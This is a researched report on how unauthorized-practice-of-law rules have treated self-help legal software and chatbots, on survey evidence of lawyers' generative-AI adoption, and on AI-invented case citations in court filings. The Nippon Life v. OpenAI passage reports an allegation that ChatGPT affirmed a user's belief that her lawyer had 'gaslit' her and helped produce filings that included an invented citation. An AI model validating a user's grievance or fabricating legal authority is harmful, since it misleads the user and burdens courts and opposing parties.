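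Courts disagree about when selling self-help legal products counts as the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Missouri's Supreme Court allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits as long as the seller gave no personal advice, while a Texas appeals court ruled in 1992 that a self-help manual on wills was itself UPL. Courts have attempted general definitions, "none of which seems adequately to describe the line", according to the Restatement, an influential summary of American law quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Many courts now decide each case on its facts instead, so a company can't be sure its product is legal until someone challenges it in court.

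### Who may own a law firm

A software company could avoid this problem by employing lawyers to advise its customers, but most states have a version of Rule 5.4, which bars non-lawyers from owning law firms or taking a share of lawyers' fees. An investor therefore can't simply finance a company in which software handles routine questions and staff lawyers handle the rest.

Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that these rules also keep small firms inefficient. A 2017 study of 40,000 customers of Clio, which sells practice-management software, found that lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. At the average rate of $260 an hour, that is $416 a day, or $52 for each hour worked, before office expenses. The lawyers spent much of their remaining time finding clients, doing administration and chasing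 payment. Hadfield argues that a large company could centralize those tasks and provide legal services for $30 to $50 an hour. Her estimate is a projection, and a company that size would have its own overheads.

Two states have loosened the rules. Arizona lets non-lawyers own law firms, and Utah created a "regulatory sandbox" in which non-lawyers and technology companies can apply for permission to offer some legal services. Elsewhere, companies have found ways around the rules. LegalZoom sells subscriptions that include consultations with independent lawyers. Barton explains that the lawyers receive a small share of the pooled monthly fees and are not paid for individual consultations, which avoids the ban on splitting fees. They take part mainly because they hope some callers will become paying clients.

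### Quicken Family Lawyer

Quicken Family Lawyer was a program for home computers that asked questions about the user's situation and filled in a form from the answers. Windows Magazine's *Quicken Family Lawyer Deluxe* (1997), a product notice, lists 88 documents, worksheets and letters for $29. The Texas Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued the program's publisher, Parsons Technology, alleging that the program was a "cyber-lawyer" that gave advice and suggested which documents to use.

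In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled for the committee and then barred Parsons from selling two versions of the program in Texas. According to Casebriefs, the court reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form requires legal skill and knowledge. By that standard, many printed guides would also count as unlicensed practice. The committee's Dallas branch had already begun investigating Nolo Press, a California publisher of self-help legal software.

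State legislators responded with a bill to exempt self-help books, websites and software. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters said there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials, while complaints about licensed lawyers were common. They also said the committee could never police so many products and was singling out the best-known publishers. Six other states had already passed similar laws.

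Opponents argued that a program that evaluates a person's facts and gives a legal opinion should need a licence, as a human would. They said a product made for the whole country might overlook peculiarities of Texas law, and that buyers of inaccurate software, unlike clients of an incompetent lawyer, could not complain to the State Bar or go to court. Parsons and another company sent witnesses to support the bill in committee, and no witness opposed it.

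The legislature passed the exemption for products that "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and it took effect immediately. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (June 1999), the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and left each side to pay its own costs. Parsons had paid for the lawsuit, lost whatever Texas sales it would have made in those months, and had to carry a warning on its product. The injunction had never applied outside Texas.

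### LegalZoom

LegalZoom launched in 2001 with the same idea, but sold its documents online. By Barton's figures, its basic will started at $89, compared with about $500 from a local lawyer. Setting up a simple company cost $79 plus filing fees, compared with $1,000 to $1,500. Barton says the company faced no serious UPL investigation until 2008, because its first customers could not have afforded a lawyer anyway. By the time lawyers noticed they were losing business, LegalZoom was well established. Courts also rarely ruled on such software. Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) reported that the coming decision in Missouri would be only the second on self-help legal software, after the one in Dallas.

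The Missouri case began in December 2009, when Todd Janson, who had bought a will through LegalZoom, sued on behalf of the company's customers in the state. Two men who had used the service for their remodelling business joined him. Customers answered a series of questions, and each answer could change the next question. Software turned the answers into a document, which employees checked for errors and formatting.

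In August 2011 the judge refused to rule for LegalZoom without a trial. Balasubramani quotes the main passages in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*. The judge did not object to blank forms, but saw "little or no difference" between LegalZoom's questionnaire and a Missouri lawyer questioning a client and then preparing a document. The company's advertising also hurt its case, because it promised that after a few simple questions "LegalZoom takes over", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that customers were helping themselves.

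Nobody had shown that LegalZoom's service harmed the plaintiffs. They never believed they were getting legal advice, and Insurance Journal's *Missouri Lawyers Challenge Legalzoom's Service* (2011) reports that their documents were by all accounts valid.

LegalZoom settled nine days after the ruling, on terms set out in a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Suggestions in Support of Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement Agreement*. The company made $6 million available for customers' claims and legal costs, including up to $1.8 million for the customers' lawyers. Recent buyers could claim 163% of what they had paid and earlier buyers 54%, because the state's triple damages applied only to recent purchases. If the fund was just large enough to pay every customer at those rates, Missourians had spent about $3.2 million on LegalZoom's documents in six and a half years. The settlement could have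 cost the company nearly twice that, but it probably cost less because customers had to file claims to be paid.

LegalZoom kept selling in Missouri but agreed to have Missouri lawyers review its templates, stop promising to take over, and offer each buyer a free telephone consultation with a Missouri lawyer. Washington State's attorney general had obtained a milder settlement in about 2010, for $20,000 in costs. Blackman (2011) reports in *LegalZoom Settles with Missouri* that LegalZoom could no longer compare its prices with lawyers' fees unless it disclosed that it was no substitute for a law firm.

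In North Carolina, LegalZoom sued first. The State Bar sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2008 but did not go to court. In 2010 the State Bar cited that letter in refusing to consider LegalZoom's application to register its prepaid legal plans, according to Eastern NC Now's *Legislation Settles Lengthy Dispute Between State Bar, LegalZoom*. LegalZoom sued in 2011, and the case was still unresolved in 2015 when the US Supreme Court decided an antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board. The board had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth, and the decision suggested that professional bodies could break competition law by shutting out unlicensed rivals. LegalZoom then filed a federal case against the State Bar as well, and the two sides settled that October.

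In *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (2015), the North Carolina Business Court recorded the parties' agreement that LegalZoom's interactive software was not the practice of law as long as the company met six conditions. A North Carolina lawyer had to review every template, and customers had to be able to see the template or finished document before paying. LegalZoom had to give customers its name and address and tell them that its forms did not replace a lawyer. It could not disclaim liability or force customers to bring disputes in another state. The agreement included no fine or admission of wrongdoing, and each side paid its own costs.

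Both sides claimed success. LegalZoom (2015) said the judgment required no material changes to its business, while Rawlings (2016), in *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action*, wrote that the State Bar had won the consumer protections it wanted. Both could be right if LegalZoom already met most of the conditions. In 2016 North Carolina wrote similar conditions into law for all websites like LegalZoom's. If every state required a lawyer licensed there to review each template, a national service would need fifty reviews per template, which LegalZoom could afford more easily than a new competitor.

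Lawsuits against LegalZoom continued. *LegalZoom Wins OK For Doc Review Deal After Calif. Appeal* (Siegal, 2014) reports a multimillion-dollar settlement over claims that the company had misled 1.4 million consumers into thinking lawyers reviewed their documents. That case was about misleading advertising, which would have been an issue even without licensing rules. Trademark lawyers in California brought claims of unauthorized practice of law in 2017, and LegalZoom was still fighting over its right to operate in 2024, 23 years after it opened, when a New Jersey plaintiff filed a class action.

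These disputes discouraged LegalZoom from offering more than documents, though they didn't make the documents expensive. In Washington it promised not to give individualized legal advice about its forms. A program that recommended a trust over a will to a customer might have broken that promise. Technology also limited what LegalZoom could offer, because software at the time was much better at following clear rules than at making judgments.

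Use of LegalZoom remained modest. At the time of the Missouri case, after about ten years in business, the company advertised more than a million customers, probably less than 1% of American adults. UPL rules can explain only part of that, because most people rarely need a will or a new company. But LegalZoom could afford years of litigation, and the rules' largest effect may have been to deter others from launching products at all.

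### Whom the rules protect

The best argument for UPL rules is that clients can't easily judge legal work. Curl and colleagues point out that its quality is hard to assess even afterwards, since a client may lose despite a good lawyer or win despite a bad one. This weakens the argument of the Texas bill's supporters, who relied on the lack of complaints. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until its author has died. Some unlicensed providers are also dishonest. Barton describes "notarios" who claim they can represent immigrants and then steal their money.

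Critics reply that the rules mainly protect lawyers' income. Barton quotes the legal scholar Deborah Rhode, who observed that bar leaders say broad bans serve the public but that support for the claim is "notable for its absence". Enforcement fits this criticism. Lawyers make most of the complaints, and they target products that compete with them for customers who can pay. Regulators mostly leave legal aid offices alone, though these offices use similar software for the very poor. Barton acknowledges his own stake in the issue, since he runs two programmes for poor clients that may themselves come close to unlicensed practice.

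If the rules were meant to protect lawyers' incomes, they didn't prevent a decline among solo practitioners, the lawyers most exposed to LegalZoom. Barton reports that solo practitioners' real income fell by a third between 1967 and 2016, which he attributes partly to an oversupply of law graduates. Their income might have fallen further without the rules. Consumers would probably lose some protection if the bans were abolished, but the LegalZoom settlements suggest that warnings, template reviews and liability for errors can address many of the concerns while the product stays on sale.

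### Chatbots that answer legal questions

For many people, the alternative to imperfect legal help is no help. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of defendants in debt collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York provides a check-box form for responding, but it asks about "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay, which few people without legal training would recognize. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers to help people complete the form. It feared that this would be the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), so it asked a federal court to rule that the First Amendment protected the advice as free speech.

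A judge agreed and blocked New York from enforcing the ban against Upsolve. The state appealed, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong First Amendment test. Upsolve lost its protection, but the court did not rule that its advice was illegal. If the First Amendment doesn't protect trained volunteers who explain a check-box form, a company whose chatbot gives similar help can't count on its protection either.

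Lawyers disagree about whether rules against the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) cover chatbots. New York's bar association has warned that chatbots "hover on the line". Some researchers argue that an AI system can't practise law because it is not a person and exercises no legal judgment, or that its answers are only information, like a court's printed guide. Either side could cite the Missouri ruling on LegalZoom. The judge stressed that a LegalZoom employee had written the program using Missouri law, and nobody at an AI company writes a chatbot's rules for Missouri wills, which could help the companies. But a chatbot is much more like a lawyer questioning a client than LegalZoom's questionnaire was, which could help their opponents.

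*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) could also help AI companies. A lawyer paid $25 an hour to review documents claimed overtime, which federal rules deny to people practising law. The Second Circuit said that someone doing tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law. *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession* (Simon, Lindsay and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the legal definition of practice will shrink as machines improve. Taken literally, this reasoning would mean that a chatbot good enough to replace a lawyer needs no licence. But the case was about wages, and a state court could easily decline to apply it to software that advises the public.

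The first major test is a lawsuit that the insurer Nippon Life filed in March 2026 against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim with the insurer in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later, but her lawyer said the settlement prevented this. According to Nippon Life, she gave ChatGPT her correspondence with the lawyer and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and its answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, which contained one invented citation. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*, a Reuters report.

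OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that it cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to abet a user's misconduct. That responds to the claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement and assisted an abuse of the courts, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, is practising law when software writes a brief. Nippon, the insurer, replies that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it built. Nippon relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, although Kalish considers the state's 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious fit. OpenAI could therefore win this case and still face a similar claim under the 1917 law. The court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss in early October 2026.

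Nippon's complaint also differs from the LegalZoom cases because the party claiming harm is an insurer that had to answer filings it considers baseless. A warning label on the software would not have spared it that expense, nor would the user's satisfaction with the product. Such expense is a stronger reason for regulation than lawyers' lost business, but courts can already penalize people who file abusive claims, whoever wrote them.

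AI companies and legislators have begun to respond. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Unlicensed Law Practice 2026* (2026). Those terms restrict users but do not by themselves stop ChatGPT from answering. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. Such a ban could still let a chatbot answer legal questions if it made clear that it was not a lawyer, much as Texas allowed software to do in 1999.

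Many people already use AI in court. Kalish cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The software makes mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. Unlike LegalZoom's forms, AI help is available for any kind of dispute, and a state that wanted to stop it would have to restrict a product that people also use for many other purposes.

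## Generative AI in legal practice since 2023

By early 2026, about three years after ChatGPT appeared, most American lawyers who answered surveys had used generative AI at work, and roughly half used it regularly. Many had started before their firms bought any AI tools. Professional rules applied from the beginning, and judges have caught hundreds of lawyers filing fabricated material generated by AI. But the rules seem to have changed how lawyers check AI output more than whether they use it.

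### What the surveys found

In 2024, 30% of lawyers in the American Bar Association's technology survey used AI, according to ABA Journal's *AI adoption is growing, but some are hesitant*. Two years later, Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) put use at 83%, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* put it at 94% among British legal professionals. Firms appear to be adopting AI much more slowly. Blake (2026), in *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*, reports that only 28% of firms with at least 20 lawyers had fully implemented generative AI, according to Best Law Firms, which ranks law firms.

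Other surveys fall in between. LawNext (2026) describes a survey by 8am, a legal software company, in which AI use more than doubled in a year. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* gives results from Clio, the practice-management company. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) tracks lawyers who use AI at least three times a week. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, covers young lawyers surveyed by the National Association for Law Placement (NALP) and its foundation. Bracketed figures in the table are the same sponsor's results from a year earlier.

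| Sponsor | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 2024 | US lawyers | Uses AI | 30% | ABA Journal |
| 8am | Sept–Oct 2025 | Over 1,300 legal professionals, mostly in very small firms | Uses general-purpose generative AI for work | 69% (31%) | LawNext |
| Law360 Pulse | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 395 law-firm lawyers | Uses AI three or more times a week | 47% (27%) | Law360 |
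| NALP | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 409 Canadian lawyers who graduated in 2022 | Uses AI regularly or as an essential part of daily work | 54% (no earlier survey) | Mach |
| Clio | 2026 | US legal professionals | Has adopted AI | 71% of solo practitioners, 75% of small firms | North Carolina Bar Association |
| Bloomberg Law | Published June 2026 | Over 700 lawyers | Uses AI at work | 83% | Bloomberg Law |
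| LexisNexis | Mid-2026 | 543 UK legal professionals | Has adopted generative AI | 94% | LexisNexis |
| Best Law Firms | Published Nov 2026 | US firms with 20 or more lawyers | Firm has fully implemented generative AI in several practice areas | 28% (11%) | Blake |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation between surveys comes from how each sponsor defines use. In 8am (2026), 28% of respondents used AI every day, 31% several times a week, 12% once a week, and 10% once a month or less, while 19% never used it. Depending on the cutoff, the same answers could produce a headline of 28%, 59%, 71% or 81%. The company's headline of 69% counts only general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Results are much closer when the definitions match. In 8am's survey, 71% of respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with 70% of the law-firm lawyers in Law360's survey.

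Several survey sponsors, namely 8am, Clio, Bloomberg Law and LexisNexis (which owns Law360), sell AI products to lawyers, so they gain if lawyers believe that competing lawyers already use AI. NALP sells no AI, and its results look lower. In its separate American survey, 48% of 2022 graduates used AI frequently or occasionally. But another 30% of the Canadian graduates had AI tools and rarely used them, and 16% did not use AI at all. Including the rare users brings the Canadian total to 84%, close to the 81% in 8am's survey. The definition of use therefore seems to matter more than the sponsor does. Sponsorship may have more influence on which questions get asked. LexisNexis, for example, reports that 81% of lawyers feel more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, which is what it sells.

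All of these surveys also depend on people choosing to answer. Suppose that half of all lawyers use AI and that users are twice as likely as non-users to respond. Two-thirds of respondents would then be users, and the survey would overstate AI use by about 17 percentage points. None of the sponsors can rule out an error of that size.

In 8am's surveys, AI use rose only from 27% to 31% in one year, then by 38 points in the next. A change in who answered could account for part of that jump. More than a third of the latest respondents were paralegals or support staff, and 83% worked alone or in firms of five or fewer lawyers. Some of the comparison figures are also inconsistent. LawNext reports that the share of users doing general research with AI rose from 46% to 58% in a year, while 8am gives the earlier figure as 26%. Still, Law360 found a large rise over roughly the same period, so much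 of the increase is probably real.

Best Law Firms set a far stricter test, counting only firms with AI tools in place across several practice areas. A year earlier, its *Law Firm AI ROI* reported that 70% of nearly 5,000 firms were exploring generative AI or running pilot projects. Lawyers at a firm still running a pilot may use AI daily, but the firm would not be among the 28% that met the test.

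### Evidence without volunteers

The US Census Bureau draws the sample for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from a register of businesses, so the survey doesn't rely on firms interested in AI to volunteer. But its industry categories group law offices with accountants, engineers and consultants, so it is of little use for measuring AI use among lawyers.

AI companies' own records avoid the problem of people misremembering or exaggerating their use. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Computing tasks accounted for 36% of use and education for 12%. The report sorted conversations by task, not by the user's occupation, so a tenant who asks about a lease could land in the same category as the lawyer who drafted it. Even an exact figure for the share of conversations about legal tasks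 would not show how many lawyers use Claude.

Appel and colleagues also cite a Gallup finding that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. Lawyers were therefore probably ahead of the average worker in adopting AI by the end of 2025, though other office workers would be a fairer comparison. Allowing for some self-selection, around half of American lawyers probably used generative AI regularly by early 2026, and around three-quarters used it at least occasionally. Either estimate could be off by ten percentage points or more.

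### Lawyers and their firms

In small offices, individual use of AI has outpaced formal adoption by firms. In 8am's survey, 69% of people used general-purpose AI, but only 46% of firms had implemented it. The gap was smaller for products made for lawyers, which 42% of individuals used and 34% of firms had adopted, up from 21% a year earlier. 8am infers that many people use AI without their firm's approval. Some must, but 45% of respondents were solo practitioners, who don't need anyone's approval. Part of the gap probably exists because lawyers who use a free chatbot don't think of that as their firm "implementing" AI.

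Confusing people with firms can also mislead in the other direction. LawNext's *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point* (2026) says that more lawyers now use generative AI than not. But its main figure is that 63% of mid-sized firms had formally adopted it, most commonly as Microsoft Copilot. As with earlier office tools, formal adoption does not show how many of a firm's lawyers used it.

Almost all of the largest law firms have adopted AI, and their lawyers are catching up. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology for Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) had AI tools made for legal work. But a smaller share of their lawyers used these tools than used older products such as electronic billing. At Norton Rose Fulbright, 80% of lawyers used the AI tools. The firms reported their own figures and chose which questions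 to answer, so those with lower adoption may not have answered.

Large firms were quicker to adopt AI at first. In the ABA's 2024 survey, 46% of firms with 100 or more lawyers used AI, compared with 18% of solo practitioners. Patrick Wright, a lawyer who helps plan the ABA's technology conference, told ABA Journal that small firms normally adopt technology first because they have no committees to persuade. He thought large firms were ahead this time because they hire the young lawyers who know AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms for the summer used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Clio's figures suggest that solo practitioners have since closed much of the gap.

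Technology chiefs at large firms say lawyers are more eager for AI than for any earlier technology. Dan Surowiec, chief information officer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Bloomberg Law that he had "never experienced this kind of pull for new technology". Katrina Dittmer of Eversheds Sutherland said that getting lawyers to adopt technology had sometimes felt like "pushing a rock uphill", but that lawyers now ask to join AI pilots. Both were praising programmes they run, and firms with little demand for AI would be unlikely to volunteer an interview. But they were comparing AI with earlier tools they had introduced to lawyers themselves, which few survey respondents could do. Many lawyers also began using AI before their firms had chosen a product, whereas firms bought Wang word processors years before their lawyers would use a keyboard.

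The sources of pressure to adopt AI differ by firm size. Bloomberg Law found that competition was the main reason firms adopted it. In 8am's survey, however, 39% of respondents felt no pressure to keep up with competitors, compared with 17% in firms with more than 20 lawyers. Norton Rose Fulbright's managing partner said that most clients expect lawyers to use AI, but only 3% of 8am's respondents said clients often ask for proof that it makes their lawyers more efficient. Few clients of small firms seem to be demanding AI the way corporate clients once demanded email.

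### How deeply lawyers use it

Lawyers use AI mostly for reading and writing tasks that they can review quickly. In 8am's survey, 58% of people who used general-purpose tools used them to draft correspondence, 58% for general research, 54% to brainstorm and 47% to summarize documents. Users of products made for lawyers most often used them for legal research (58%) and drafting documents (49%). Young Canadian lawyers in firms reported similar uses, with 57% of AI users using it to compile and synthesize information, 54% for legal research and 41% to draft documents.

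8am's results only weakly support its interpretation that lawyers keep confidential work away from general-purpose chatbots. Among users of general-purpose tools and users of legal tools alike, 47% summarized documents, which usually means giving the software a client's papers. Letters to clients are also confidential, and lawyers drafted them more often with general-purpose tools than with legal ones.

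The time savings are useful but modest. Of those who used AI, 38% said it saved one to five hours a week, 14% said six to ten, 5% said 11 to 15, and 4% said 16 or more. 33% said it improved their work without saving time, and 6% reported no benefit. Taking the middle of each range, and 16 hours for the top group, gives an average across all users of about three and a half hours a week, or 9% of a 40-hour week. These are users' own estimates, and few people time themselves doing a task with and without AI. Bloomberg Law likewise says AI is no "efficiency bombshell". It also found no sign that lawyers' skills were eroding.

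AI use varies considerably by type of practice. About 40% of immigration practitioners used AI every day, probably because they prepare many similar forms and often work in several languages. Jen Leonard, a consultant quoted by Law360, thinks most lawyers still use AI for "surface level" tasks such as polishing emails. But the survey found double-digit growth in the use of AI for reviewing contracts, preparing for trial and drafting court filings, where errors can do more harm.

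Enthusiasm has fallen as use has grown. Among the heaviest AI users in Law360's survey, the share who felt positive about AI fell from 73% to 51% in a year, and most of the others were neutral. Some of that decline may only reflect the arrival of many lawyers who were less keen to begin with, since the share using AI at least three times a week rose by three-quarters. Joe Green, chief innovation officer at the firm Gunderson Dettmer, offered a different explanation, that lawyers who try harder tasks find the software needs more work than they expected.

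In the LexisNexis surveys, concern about inaccurate output rose from 57% at the beginning of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026, while adoption kept climbing. Lawyers evidently don't have to trust a tool fully before they use it. Chambers' *Associates at firms with strongest technology practices among least confident AI users* reports that junior lawyers at the firms with the best technology practices are among the least confident in using AI, perhaps because firms that take AI seriously also teach their staff more about how it fails.

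### The ABA's opinion and judges' orders

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release. Like the committee's 1999 opinion on email, it applied existing duties to a new tool. Lawyers must understand the tool's risks, protect clients' information, supervise how their staff use it, and avoid misleading courts. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a system that may learn from it.

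According to passages quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion says that how much checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer can therefore glance over a list of brainstormed ideas but has to look up every case in a brief. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025), a study of public defenders, summarizes the opinion more strictly, as requiring lawyers to verify all output.

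Under the opinion, managing lawyers also "must establish clear policies" on AI, but many have not. In 8am's survey, taken more than a year later, 43% of respondents said their firm had no policy and no plans for one, and only 9% had a written policy that the firm enforced. More than half (54%) said their firm offered no AI training and did not intend to. These numbers probably overstate the problem, since solo practitioners have little reason to write a policy for themselves. Among the firms surveyed by Best Law Firms, the share with clear policies for client work rose from 14% to 47% in a year, and the share that trained staff in AI's risks rose from 22% to 63%. For firms with 150 or more lawyers, the reported share with policies rose from 19% to 95%. An increase that large may partly reflect a change in the question, but large firms have plainly become more careful.

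Judges have issued more than 100 orders about AI, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice*. These range from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements that lawyers disclose their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it.

Newer rules focus on the accuracy of citations. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) reports that a proposal from California's State Bar would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and that a Texas proposal would require anyone signing a filing to vouch for its citations and quotations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar change to another set of court rules. A disclosure requirement gives lawyers a reason to avoid AI, since admitting its use might invite suspicion, but a duty to verify citations adds little work for lawyers who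 already check them, whatever tool produced them.

### Invented citations

The best-known failure of legal AI is the hallucination, a false statement that the system presents as fact, such as a citation to an invented case. The landmark example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions it had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court could not find the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge punished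 them partly for defending the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited count of such cases, which had reached 2,334 worldwide by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total is often misread as the number of lawyers punished, but some decisions contain only a warning, and many concern people without lawyers. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries as of October involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October.

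The problem may be easing. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But counts for recent quarters are always incomplete, because he keeps finding older cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from before 2026, almost a third more than that earlier count. A similar revision could erase the 19% fall between the first and third quarters.

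In June, before the third-quarter figures were available, *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion. It found that invented citations were still increasing in court filings and that error rates were not falling consistently from one GPT model to the next. Hicks points out that even if fake cases become rare, AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, which no citation check will catch.

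AI products made for lawyers have not removed the risk of false answers. *Commit or Abstain* cites a study in which legal research tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. In a separate test, general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Those results predate the current models, but in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers, in a case where a lawyer had relied on CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American firms, had to apologize to a bankruptcy judge for a filing full of errors.

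Penalties are usually small unless the lawyer tries to hide the mistake. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the American lawyer cases. The median was $3,000, and the maximum, about $110,000, came in an Oregon case where the court found a cover-up. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who fined two lawyers $3,000 but excused a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* covers a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations.

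Few lawyers face any of this. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 2026 figures amount to roughly one case a year for every 2,800 of them. The risk is higher for those who file in court, since many lawyers never do, and nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed. Charlotin doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered". The British total is much smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, although LexisNexis reports almost universal adoption there. Court records are easier to search in the United States, which probably explains some of the difference.

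### Did the rules hold AI back?

The rules did not prevent rapid adoption. Use grew quickly in 2025, after *Mata v. Avianca* and Opinion 512, even as American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 to 207 that year. It might have grown faster without them. In the ABA's 2024 survey, three-quarters of respondents said that worries about hallucinations had made them hesitate. In 8am's survey, 46% called data security a significant barrier to adoption by firms, 42% named ethical concerns, and 39% named lawyer-client privilege, but only 24% named cost.

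Professional rules are difficult to separate from ordinary caution in these answers, because any business would worry about leaking customers' data or relying on false information. Lawyers in firms and lawyers employed by companies hold the same licences and owe the same duties of competence and confidentiality. Yet in Law360's survey, 56% of company lawyers used AI at least three times a week, compared with 47% of lawyers in firms. Licensing alone cannot explain that gap. Company lawyers file fewer briefs, though, so they have less reason to fear a judge.

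The delay is clearest inside large firms. Surowiec said that lawyers at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner were eager to use AI but were slowed by the time the firm needed to vet products, train people and set up controls. Much of that work is meant to protect clients' information and prevent false filings. Solo practitioners have the same duties, but they can start using a chatbot without a committee's approval.

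To support checking, firms have written policies and trained staff, courts are adopting verification rules, and both Charlotin and the non-profit Free Law Project offer software that compares citations with real records. How carefully lawyers follow the policies and rules or use the software is much less certain. Checking also takes time, which may be one reason a third of the AI users in 8am's survey reported better work but no hours saved.

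## Medicine: electronic records, computer-aided mammography and generative AI

Doctors have taken up AI about as fast as lawyers, and mostly for similar work, such as summarizing documents and drafting notes. Two earlier medical technologies spread because the government paid for them, which has no close parallel in law. Hospitals were slow to buy electronic records until a 2009 law offered them money. Radiologists widely adopted software for reading mammograms after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for it, and large studies then found that it did not help. Medicine also has a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that must approve or clear many devices before anyone can sell them, while no agency does this for legal software.

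### Paying hospitals to go electronic

An electronic health record replaces the paper chart that holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. Jha, DesRoches and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals*, found that 1.5% of hospitals had a comprehensive system in every clinical unit and another 7.6% had a basic one in at least one unit. By then nearly every American lawyer had been using a computer for years. Hospitals named the cost of buying and maintaining a system as the main barrier to adoption.

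An electronic record is of little use until doctors, nurses and pharmacists all enter their information in it, whereas a word processor helped a law office immediately, even if only one typist used it. Much of the benefit of electronic records also goes to someone other than the buyer. If a hospital avoids repeating a blood test, the patient and the insurer save money, while the hospital has paid for the software and may lose a fee.

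The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 gave hospitals and doctors a financial reason to adopt electronic records. From 2011, Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) paid extra to those who could show "meaningful use" of an electronic system. From 2015, Medicare reduced its payments to those who could not.

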